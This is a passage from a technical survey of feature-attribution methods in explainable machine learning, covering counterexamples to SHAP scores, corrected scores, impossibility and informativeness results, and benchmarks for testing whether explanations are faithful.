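The problem also occurs when the outputs are ordinary quantities. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a model with two features. Its output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1, 1 − 6α at (0, 0) and 1 + 2α at (0, 1). At (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output but scores 0, while the irrelevant x₂ scores α. Since α can be any number except 0, the irrelevant feature's score can be as large as we like. Using (0, 0) as a single baseline doesn't help much, because x₂ then scores 4α and x₁ only 2α.

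Such examples can occur even when the output has no sudden jumps. Létoffé and colleagues give a continuous model on the square from (0, 0) to (2, 2) whose rate of change is bounded (it is Lipschitz). At (1, 1), x₁ again scores 0 and x₂ scores α, although x₁ = 1 again guarantees an output of 1. They also report counterexamples that are differentiable any number of times.

### How often the rankings disagree

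Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and return 0 or 1. They treated all 16 inputs of each function as equally likely and ranked features by the absolute value of their scores.

| What happens for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
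| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |

These shares are high partly because a function is counted even if the problem occurs on only one of its 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. In more than 1,500 combinations, every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one.

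Most of these functions do not resemble a trained model, so the results for decision trees trained on six small data sets are more informative. The share of inputs at which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one ranged from 3% to 59%. For one input with nine features, the second- and third-ranked features were both irrelevant. No relevant feature scored zero in any of these trees, so the most striking failure may be rare in practice.

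The SHAP software estimates Shapley values. In the same experiments, its ranking of the features matched the exact Shapley ranking for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs. Users may therefore see a wrong ranking even if exact Shapley values would have given a good one.

Counting functions one by one is impractical beyond a few features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, instead prove that for any number of features from three upwards, there are models in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score, and from four upwards, models in which it has the highest score. For the first result, they take two functions, g and h, where h is 1 for every input that makes g 1 and for some others. A new feature z switches between them, so the model returns g if z = 0 and h if z = 1. For an input with z = 1 where both functions return 0, any values of the other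 features that guarantee h = 0 also guarantee g = 0, so z is irrelevant. But h is 1 more often than g, so learning that z = 1 raises the expected output, and z gets a positive score.

The proofs also give minimum numbers of affected functions, but these are very low. With four features, the formula guarantees one function in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, whereas the full count found 40,448. As the number of features grows, the guaranteed number shrinks towards zero as a share of all functions. The theorems therefore prove that bad cases always exist but show almost nothing about how common they are. Another paper by Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extends the counterexamples to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes.

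### Keeping the Shapley value and changing the game

Marques-Silva and colleagues do not conclude that we should abandon the Shapley value. They blame the value function and propose a different one:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

The Shapley values of this game, which they call corrected SHAP scores, are zero exactly for the irrelevant features. Fixing more features never removes a guarantee, so no marginal contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel out as they did for x₁ in the tree. If a feature belongs to an abductive explanation, adding it to the rest of that explanation raises v from 0 to 1, so its score is positive. If it belongs to none, any set that guarantees the prediction still does so without it, so all its contributions are 0.

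| Model and input | SHAP scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree at (1, 1, 2) | 0, 1/12, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Lender's model at (1, 1, 1) | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Lender's model at (1, 0, 1) | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

Researchers use games of this type to study voting, where a coalition either wins or loses and the Shapley value measures each voter's power. The new value function also removes the problem with class names, because it depends only on whether the prediction changes. For numerical outputs, someone has to choose how close two outputs must be to count as the same.

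Scores that are zero exactly for irrelevant features can be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point to a class of Boolean circuits for which a fast algorithm can compute exact SHAP scores, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features also decides relevance, so a fast exact algorithm for such scores on these circuits would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

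Finding even one abductive explanation is easy for some models and hard for others. Marques-Silva's conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the position in 2022. Fast algorithms existed for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. The task was hard in theory but manageable in practice for random forests and boosted trees, and hard in both respects for neural networks.

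The group's software, nuSHAP, estimates corrected scores by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, it checks only a sample of inputs, so its "guarantee" means that the sample contains no counterexample. This is much weaker than the definition that motivated the method.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular data sets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured the overlap between the two methods' top five features on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the first few places the most weight. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower data to 0 on the digits. The iris result doesn't fit their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, though iris has only four features, so any two rankings of them will overlap a good deal. The two methods often disagree, but the comparison can't establish which ranking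 is better unless we assume that relevance is the right standard.

### Is relevance the right standard?

Létoffé and colleagues call a set of scores misleading if it gives an irrelevant feature a non-zero score or a relevant feature a score of zero. Their counterexamples prove that SHAP scores can be misleading in this sense. But a SHAP score measures something else, which is how much a feature's value moves the average output as we learn the features one by one. In the lender's model, high business profits do raise the expected output of someone whose employment status we don't yet know, and the score of 1/8 correctly reflects this.

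Huang and Marques-Silva reply that researchers have promised more than this. They quote an early paper in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko state that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true of SHAP if "no influence" means that the feature never changes the average output for any set of known features, but false if it means that the feature is never needed to guarantee or change this prediction. A reader who has never seen the value function could easily assume the second meaning.

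Relevance also leaves out information, as the case of the loan applicant from the first section shows. The applicant's score was four points too low, and an income of 47 instead of 40, a debt of 22 instead of 30, or eight years in the job instead of six would each have been enough for approval. The refusal is therefore guaranteed only if we fix all three features, so each gets a corrected score of ⅓. The SHAP scores of −6, −5 and +4 show that income and debt counted against the application and time in the job counted in its favour. The corrected scores show none of this, since they cannot be negative and always sum to 1 instead of the gap in credit points.

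A single exception also breaks a guarantee. If fixing some features keeps the prediction the same for all but one of a million possible inputs, v is 0, just as it is when the prediction changes half the time. The exception may be an input that never occurs in practice. An average reflects how common the exceptions are. Someone who must certify that a safety system will not change its decision needs the guarantee, but someone who wants to know what usually drives a credit score probably doesn't.

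Other researchers have defended SHAP on practical grounds. Létoffé and colleagues quote work by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but cites its wide use and its part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. They are right about popularity, but the call for reassessment is persuasive only where a conclusion depended on a feature being necessary or sufficient for a prediction. (The NeurIPS conference rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. Its authors recommend reading the public reviews.)

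### Axioms for explanations that give reasons

Explanations that give reasons instead of scores need axioms of their own. The definition of an abductive explanation already requires that the features guarantee the prediction and that none of them is superfluous. Some popular rule-based methods do not meet the first requirement. Marques-Silva and Huang note that the rules produced by Anchors may not be logically sound.

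Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim studied such requirements more generally in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022), for methods that give the reasons behind a class rather than behind one prediction. They proved that two of their axioms, each plausible alone, are incompatible. Dropping one axiom leads to methods that return sufficient reasons, and dropping the other leads to methods that return necessary reasons. For example, if a lender approves anyone with a guarantor or a large deposit, a guarantor is sufficient for approval but not necessary. If the lender requires both, a guarantor is necessary but not sufficient.

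Amgoud and Ben-Naim also found that methods which draw their reasons from a limited data set violate some of the axioms, including one that rules out incorrect explanations. Suppose a lender's records contain only two applicants, a homeowner with no missed payments who got a loan and a tenant with missed payments who was refused. The rules "homeowners get loans" and "people with missed payments are refused" both fit these records, but they contradict each other for a homeowner with missed payments. Checking the rules against every possible input would prevent this, because the model's output for that homeowner would be an exception to at least one of them.

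## What can a user infer from scores that satisfy the axioms?

It is less clear what a user can conclude from a score, even one that satisfies every axiom, than from an explanation that guarantees a prediction. Suppose a model predicts the benefit of a drug from its dose x as f(x) = 3x − x². A patient takes a dose of 2, and the baseline is no drug. Every efficient method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, gives the dose a score of +2, because the dose is the only feature and must receive the whole difference f(2) − f(0) = 2. Yet a slightly higher dose would lower the predicted benefit, which peaks at a dose of 1.5 and falls from 2 to 1.89 when the dose rises from 2 to 2.1.

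The score is correct because the model predicts that the patient is 2 points better off with the drug than without it. But the score is not a reason to raise the dose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing for questions like whether to raise the dose.

### Reading a score as a test

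"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output rises when the feature does, and answers it by looking at the score. Any rule for turning scores into answers has two success rates. One is its lowest chance of being right on any model where the answer is yes, and the other is its lowest chance on any model where the answer is no. A user who ignores the score and says yes with probability p has success rates of p and 1 − p, which sum to 1, while a perfect rule's rates would sum to 2.

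According to the theorem, no rule based on the scores of an efficient and linear method can get above 1 if two assumptions hold. First, the question concerns only the model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline does not lie entirely inside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood does not limit its behaviour outside. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption.

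The drug model shows how the proof works. Suppose we keep the curve for doses between 1.6 and 2.4, where the predicted benefit falls as the dose rises, and redraw the rest so that the predicted benefit without the drug is −4 instead of 0. The score at a dose of 2 is now 2 − (−4) = 6. If we redraw the curve to start at 9, the score is −7. We can obtain any score s by making the curve start at 2 − s, without changing it near the patient's dose. We can do the same with a model whose predicted benefit rises near a dose of 2, so every score is compatible with both a rising and a falling curve there. If a rule outputs yes for a score of +2 with probability p, it is right with probability p for a rising model with that score and 1 − p for a falling one. Its worst-case rates of being right for rising and falling models therefore cannot sum to more than 1.

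When the model has several features, we add a function of just one of them that is zero near the input and non-zero at the baseline. By linearity, the new scores are the old scores plus the added function's scores. The other features are dummies in that function, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients attribute its whole change between the baseline and the input to the one feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* covers interventional SHAP and leaves conditional SHAP to future work.

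The theorem is about what a user can learn from the scores of methods that satisfy their axioms, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It does not show that the axioms contradict one another or that no method can have every desirable property, though the paper's title can suggest either. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which violates efficiency. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that users can answer questions about a sufficiently small neighbourhood from the gradient. At a dose of 2 the gradient is −1, so a slightly higher dose lowers the predicted benefit. The gradient is less useful for large changes. At a dose of 1 it is +1, but tripling the dose lowers the predicted benefit from 2 to 0.

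### How often is the sign wrong?

A worst-case theorem can be proved with a few unusual models that a user will probably never meet, such as a drug model with a curve redrawn to mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate how often the score has the wrong sign on average. For a simple class of randomly drawn models and a baseline distribution with a mean of zero, this happens between a quarter and half of the time. The calculation in their proof gives about 29%.

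This average depends on how we draw the models. Suppose the models are quadratics ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from the same normal distribution around zero, and the baseline is 0. The sign of the score then disagrees with the sign of the slope in only about 7% of cases at x = 2, and in no more than 11% at any input. So the score's sign can be fairly good evidence of the slope's sign if the models we are likely to meet curve only a little between baseline and input. Nobody knows the corresponding percentage for the networks people train, so it has to be measured.

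Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular and three image data sets and trained ten networks on each. They explained 20 examples and tried 40 thresholds for turning a score into a yes or a no. One task was recourse, which means finding out whether changing a feature would improve the outcome for the person concerned. The other was to find out whether the model relied on a spurious feature, one that should not matter. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. The comparison also included the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. None of these three satisfies efficiency, so the theorem does not predict how they will do. (Recourse faces a further obstacle, because in general no single attribution method can always point to a helpful change and also be robust.)

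The paper's practical advice is to define the task and then query the model directly, rather than switch to one of these methods. The doctor can answer the question about the dose by running the model at 2 and at 2.1. To do this, the doctor must first decide that an increase of 0.1 is the one that matters, a decision users can avoid with a feature attribution.

Direct queries require many more runs of the model when the question involves many features at once. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a bound on the number of runs needed and give an example with 20,000 runs, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of features. A grid with ten values per feature takes 100 runs for two features and ten billion for ten. Random sampling takes fewer runs but can miss a small region where the model behaves differently. For a question about one feature of one applicant, though, it's hard to see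 why anyone would prefer an indirect answer from SHAP, which also needs many runs.

### One score or a whole curve?

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply that such tests are based on a misunderstanding of what SHAP measures. A SHAP score gives the height of a curve, not its slope, and they call gradient-like tests of it "ill-posed". If we compute the score at many doses instead of one, we get 2 at a dose of 1, 2.25 at 1.5, 2 at 2 and 0 at 3. These scores trace the curve 3x − x², and a user can see it fall after 1.5.

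A score of zero on one input does not show that the model ignores the feature. Enouen and Liu give the example of the model cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = ¼, the score of x₁ is 0 because the cosine is zero there, but x₁ still affects the output at other values. To check whether a feature matters to the model as a whole, they recommend looking at the variance of its score over many inputs.

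Their own theorem limits this defence, because it shows that SHAP is enough to answer every question about a class of models if and only if none of the models contains feature interactions. Without interactions, each feature's score depends on that feature alone, so one curve per feature describes the whole model. When features do interact, SHAP divides the effect of each interaction equally among the features involved, and the curves no longer show which effects produced a score. The theorem uses conditional SHAP, for which correlated features also count as interacting when they carry the same information.

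Enouen and Liu turn the theorem into a practical check. A generalised additive model (GAM) is a sum of functions that each take one feature, so it has no interaction terms. If a GAM trained on the same data matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, they consider SHAP scores generally trustworthy for that data set. If it doesn't, the user should be wary. GAMs often match the original model on tabular data, but the gap was large on a bird image classification task.

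The check is better for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. Two equally accurate models can give many applicants different predictions, so matching predictions are stronger evidence than matching accuracy. When features are correlated, even a perfect match is not enough. Enouen and Liu also prove that some additive models then fail the condition of their theorem. One such model is f = x₁ when x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, where conditional SHAP credits both features equally. If a GAM predicts as well as the original model, the lender could use the GAM instead, which needs no post hoc explanation.

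### When does an explanation narrow down the possible models?

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues starts from a question about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines more generally how much an explanation adds to what the user already knew. A user who has seen a prediction f(x) knows that the model belongs to some class and returns f(x) for this input. The explanation then rules out the models in that class that would have received a different explanation.

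The refused loan applicant can learn a lot from the scores if the class of possible models is small. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender's model is linear and what the average applicant's values are. Dividing the scores of −6, −5 and +4 by the applicant's differences from the average (−10, +10 and +2) gives the weights 0.6, −0.5 and 2, and the total of 51 then gives the constant 30. Only one linear model fits these numbers. If the baseline were the successful applicant instead, the weight for income would remain unknown, because both people earn 40.

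Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one model, and informative if it makes the remaining class less complex. The second condition matters because a user can easily rule out a few models without learning anything useful. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero everywhere except at the tree's cut-off points, where it doesn't exist. A gradient of zero therefore excludes only trees with a cut-off exactly at the applicant's values, and leaves the class as complex as before.

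They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. We draw n inputs at random and label each +1 or −1 by a coin toss. We then find the model in the class with the largest average product of output and label. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of this largest value over many draws. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels has complexity 1, and a class with a single model has complexity 0. For two inputs, the class of constant functions between −1 and 1 has complexity ½, because a constant can fit both labels when they match, which happens half the time, and achieves at most 0 when they differ.

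By this standard, an explanation can be faithful and still useless. Günther and colleagues imagine a method that explains a prediction by repeating it. The explanation depends on the model, concerns the right input and contains no error, but it does not narrow the set of models the user considers possible.

### Which methods are informative about which models?

Günther and colleagues apply the definition to gradients, interventional SHAP scores, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule such as "debt above 25 and income below 45", together with its precision, the share of inputs covered by the rule that get the same prediction. A perfect anchor has a precision of 100%. A counterfactual is an input with a different prediction. It is strong if it is guaranteed to be the nearest such input, and weak otherwise. All four kinds of explanation are exact, so estimation errors do not affect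 the results.

| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; linear functions with tiny ripples | Linear functions; functions with bounded, slowly changing gradients; polynomials of bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP scores | Decision trees of any depth; GAMs built from such trees | Decision trees of limited depth |
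| Imperfect anchor | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | — | Decision trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth; functions with a bounded rate of change, if the output at the counterfactual is known |
| Strong counterfactual | — | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

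We can change a function in a tiny region around the input to give it any gradient there, while leaving it unchanged at all the other sampled inputs. Knowing the gradient therefore does not reduce the class's ability to fit random labels. To prevent this, we must limit how quickly the gradient changes as well as its size, so that its value at one point limits the function's behaviour nearby.

The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP runs the model on inputs from all over the data. The result holds because the scores for an input x depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A sufficiently deep tree can put each of any finite number of sampled inputs in its own leaf (the end of a branch, where the tree returns one value), with each leaf small enough to contain no input that shares a feature value with x.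 Adjusting the rest of the tree can then give the required average and scores. The same method works for GAMs, even though SHAP recovers each GAM component exactly, up to a constant, at the value being explained.

A limit on depth prevents this because a tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If fitting the sampled inputs takes all of them, none are left to adjust the tree's average output. By efficiency, the SHAP scores fix that average, so some labellings become impossible and the complexity falls.

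Inputs that never occur can also make scores uninformative. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each square of a known grid. SHAP scores are informative about these functions when the data cover the whole grid and the sample is large enough, but not when all the data lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and the functions average zero. In that case, the values in the squares without data affect the scores but not the prediction for any input that occurs.

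Adding to the explanation, instead of limiting the class, can also restore information. Günther and colleagues propose that the developer certify how fast the explanation can change within some distance of the input. In the drug example, the gradient at a dose of 2 is −1. Suppose the developer also certifies that, within 0.5 of that dose, the gradient changes by at most 2 per unit of dose. The gradient must then be negative at every dose between 1.5 and 2.5, so the doctor knows that the predicted benefit falls throughout that range. From the gradient alone, the doctor cannot conclude anything about any particular higher dose. But someone has to prove the certified bound, and for a large network that may be as hard as answering the doctor's question directly.

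### How much does "not informative" rule out?

Günther and colleagues conclude that a user cannot deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations unless the developer assures the user that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. They also doubt that such explanations can satisfy legal duties to explain automated decisions. The first claim goes further than their definition allows. The SHAP scores in the loan example sum to −7, so an applicant with a score of 51 can work out that the average is 58, whatever kind of model the lender uses. Under their definition, this fact about the model counts as no information only because an arbitrarily deep tree can have an average of 58 and still fit any finite set of random labels.

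If a lender refuses 99% of the applicants covered by an imperfect anchor, those applicants have learned something useful about the lender. The anchor is still uninformative about deep trees by the definition, since a tree can place its exceptions wherever the random labels require them. Rademacher complexity is therefore a rather pessimistic measure, because it depends on the best fit that any remaining model can achieve, however unlikely that model is.

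The paper's title is also broader than its theorems, since perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are informative about trees of any depth. Both describe a whole region in which the prediction stays the same, but they are hard to obtain. Günther and colleagues note that practical software looks for a nearby input with a different prediction and does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

Scores can count as "informative" while revealing very little, because the definition requires only that the complexity falls, by any amount. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves and a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million, but SHAP scores count as informative about both classes. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this and say the next step is to measure how much the complexity falls. They also point out that image classifiers with bounded curvature can still be accurate, so a "simple" model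 need not be a toy model.

They say that the negative results hold for any number of explanations because a set of uninformative explanations is uninformative too, but this isn't true in general. Two explanations can be uninformative separately and informative together, just as neither of two coin tosses alone reveals whether the coins match. The proofs for very rich model classes do seem to extend to many explanations, since we can adjust a model around many inputs at once. In practice, a hundred scores along a dose range, as in Enouen and Liu's curve, can be convincing evidence if the user has reason to believe that the model's output doesn't change abruptly between those doses.

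Both sets of negative results assume that the user knows very little about the model, but a practitioner usually knows more. Suppose the doctor knows that the developer allowed the predicted benefit to move in only one direction as the dose increases, but doesn't know which. The doctor can then conclude from a score of +2 at a dose above the baseline that the predicted benefit rises over at least part of the range and never falls. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues no longer applies, because we can't redraw the curve freely away from the patient's dose. The same inference works with several features, for both Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP with a single baseline, as long as the direction is the same whatever values the other features take. Lenders sometimes impose such constraints, for instance that a higher income must never count against an applicant, but a user who already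 knows the direction doesn't need a score to find it.

### What question does the number answer?

Two of the researchers behind the informativeness results had earlier described the underlying problem in less technical terms. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, just as a mean is a statistic of a data set. Both reduce something complicated to a few numbers. In their view, a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive idea and its relation to that idea is clear.

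Feature attributions are meant to show which features are important to a prediction. Bordt and colleagues argue that attributions do not yet have an interpretation, because different methods give very different scores and so cannot all be measuring the same kind of importance. This disagreement would matter little if one method were known to be right. One way to show that is to list the properties any measure of importance must have and prove that only one formula has them all. Shapley's theorem has this form, but it does not determine which value function to use or what a user may do with the scores.

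A clear definition does not prevent misreading either. Bordt and colleagues compare explanations with the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Its meaning is settled, but people still often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues recommend designing explanation methods to answer specific questions, and accept that many of these methods take some expertise to use.

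Günther and colleagues count counterfactuals among the explanations that do have an interpretation, because it is clear which questions a counterfactual answers and which it doesn't. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that an income of 47 instead of 40 would have been enough. The applicant knows exactly what that means for this application but should not assume that it holds for anyone else's. For a rich class of models, this counterfactual is weak and therefore uninformative in Günther and colleagues' sense, but it may be all the applicant wanted to know.

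## How is faithfulness tested when the true explanation is unknown?

A lender can check a counterfactual by running the model once with the changed input, such as an income of 47 instead of 40. Feature scores are harder to check, because no single run isolates one feature's contribution when features interact. People also can't compare the scores with the model's own logic, because that logic is inaccessible to them, as *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out. Researchers therefore predict what should happen if the scores are right, and test whether it does.

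### Deleting and inserting features

In 2019, Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, described the common way to check explanations of single predictions: alter the input as the explanation suggests and see how the prediction changes. The deletion test does this one feature at a time:

1. Rank the features by score.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline value, such as zero or the average, and run the model.
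3. Do the same with the next feature, and continue until none is left.
4. Plot the output against the number of deleted features. A fast fall counts as a good result.

The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a fast rise is good. The two tests can contradict each other. Take the model 6x₁x₂ + 5x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero:

| Ranking | Output during deletion | Output during insertion |
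|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 11, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5, 11 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 11, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 11 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 11, 5, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 6, 11 |

The first ranking is the best of the three on deletion and the worst on insertion. Deleting either x₁ or x₂ is enough to destroy their interaction, but restoring it takes both. The first ranking also puts x₁ and x₂ at opposite ends, although they are interchangeable. (The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 5, which give the second ranking.)

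A more familiar objection is that deletion produces unnatural inputs. The model x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂) from an earlier section returns x₁ on all real data, where x₂ always equals x₁. At (1, 1), setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 11, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it to 0. Some versions of the test ignore the direction of the change and would rate x₂ ten times as important as x₁, because of an input that never occurs.

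Deletion tests also mix faithfulness with brevity. When a hundred pixels contribute equally to an output, deleting them in a perfectly ranked order lowers the output by only 1% per pixel, but when the output depends on just three pixels, it disappears almost at once. Both explanations are accurate, but the shorter one gets a much better result. Because the test uses only the order of the features, it can't detect scores that are wrong in size.

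### Retraining without the top features

Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid unnatural inputs by retraining the model. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on images with missing pixels, the gaps alone should not cause errors. A large fall suggests that the deleted pixels carried information that the remaining ones did not.

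The retrained model is different from the one the explanation describes. Suppose a data set contains two identical columns and the original model uses only the first. A faithful explanation identifies that column, but when we delete it, the new model can use the copy without losing any accuracy. ROAR then gives the faithful explanation the same result as one that identifies an irrelevant column. In images, the pattern of deleted pixels can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation highlights the strokes of a handwritten 7, removing them may leave a hole in the shape of a 7, which the new model can learn to recognise.

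### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the ranking with a numerical prediction. Let Φ be a list of scores per unit of change, like a gradient, and let I be a random change to the input. If we subtract I from the input, the scores imply that the output falls by I·Φ, which is each feature's change times its score, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

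INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

For the loan model, the weights 0.6, −0.5 and 2 have an infidelity of zero for every possible I. For other models, the infidelity depends on which changes we choose. The drug model f(x) = 3x − x² has a slope of −1 at a dose of 2, and its average slope between no drug and that dose is +1. If I is always 0.1, the infidelity is 0.0001 for a score of −1 and 0.036 for a score of +1. If I is always 2, which takes the patient off the drug, the infidelity is 16 for a score of −1 and zero for a score of +1.

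Yeh and colleagues proved that several familiar methods are optimal for particular changes:

| Change to the input | Scores with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | Gradient |
| One feature set to zero | Occlusion (leave-one-out) |
| All features moved to the baseline together | Any scores that satisfy efficiency |
| Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley value |

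(In the last three rows, we first multiply each score by the feature's change to get a contribution to the output.)

Yeh and colleagues also designed an explanation to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed from an image. On the MNIST digits, it had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP and 1.88 for Integrated Gradients. This comparison used the same measure the explanation was designed to minimise, so it was bound to have the lowest infidelity, apart from estimation error. When they used SHAP's own distribution of changes instead, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

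### Randomising the model's weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a less demanding test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map shows the score of each pixel in an image. Replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers should change this map. For example, the gradient of the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. Adebayo's team randomised either the whole network, sometimes layer by layer, or only one layer, and compared the maps before and after.

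A companion test compares the original model with one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it, did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Both methods had done well on other measures.

A method that combined the weights arbitrarily would also pass the test, so passing proves very little. Failing is more informative, but whether a method fails can depend on details of the procedure. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of an image classifier and correlated the pixel rankings before and after. For the gradient, Integrated Gradients and smoothed versions of both, the correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18, which they counted as a pass. When they ignored the signs of the scores, as many saliency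 maps do, the correlations rose to between 0.57 and 0.62. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how the new weights are drawn.

The choice of images also affects the test's result. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will outline that object, whether or not the network has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate models to recognise each. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random model. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

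### Models with a known explanation

Another approach is to construct a case in which we know which features matter. The easiest way is to design a data set and train a model on it, but the model may not use the features the designer intended. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) created images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label, but the network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Comparing its explanations with the intended features would have marked down a faithful method for leaving out the centre.

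One remedy is to check what the trained model uses. Yeh and colleagues put a photograph of a bird or a frog next to a caption and replaced the photograph with one from a random class 60% of the time. The trained model was 98% accurate with only the caption and about 50% accurate with only the photograph, which is good evidence that it relied on the caption.

Zhang and colleagues went further and set the network's weights by hand, so they know exactly which pixels it uses. Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels by detecting each colour and counting. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so its structure resembles that of an ordinary image classifier. For this network, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave some of them positive scores and others negative scores, even when they were close together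 and had similar colours.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to examine deletion tests. They added channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and feed unpredictable signals into the count, to imitate how a trained network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Filling a deleted patch with a new colour can then change the output for reasons unrelated to the patch, so they conclude that such tests are unreliable.

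A method's failure on a hand-built network shows that it doesn't work on every model of that type. Passing is weaker evidence, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a network trained on photographs may work quite differently from one that counts colours. *XAI-Units*, a more recent benchmark, is modelled on the unit tests that programmers use to check small parts of a program separately.

### AXE: predicting the model from real data

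Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for a measure of faithfulness:

- Local contextualization: the measure should not always prefer the same explanation for different inputs.
- Model relativism: it should not always prefer the same explanation for different models.
- On-manifold evaluation: the result should not depend on what the model does with inputs unlike the real data.

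The first principle rules out treating a linear model's weights as the correct explanation of all its predictions, as benchmarks often do. In the loan model, years in the job has the largest weight, but for the refused applicant it has the smallest of the three scores in magnitude (−6, −5 and +4). A benchmark based on the weights would mark those scores as wrong, although they are exact Shapley values.

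Their own measure, AXE, uses only the n features with the largest scores. It finds the k real data points closest to the input on those features and guesses the model's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours. The AXE score is the accuracy of these guesses over the data set.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that returns 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. If an explanation of the prediction at (2, 2) names x₁, the nearest neighbours on x₁ nearly all have an output of 1, and the score is close to 1. If it names x₂, the neighbours come from both upper clusters, and the score is about 0.5. Adding small random noise to x₁ doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the output stays at 1 unless the noise is large enough to make x₁ negative.

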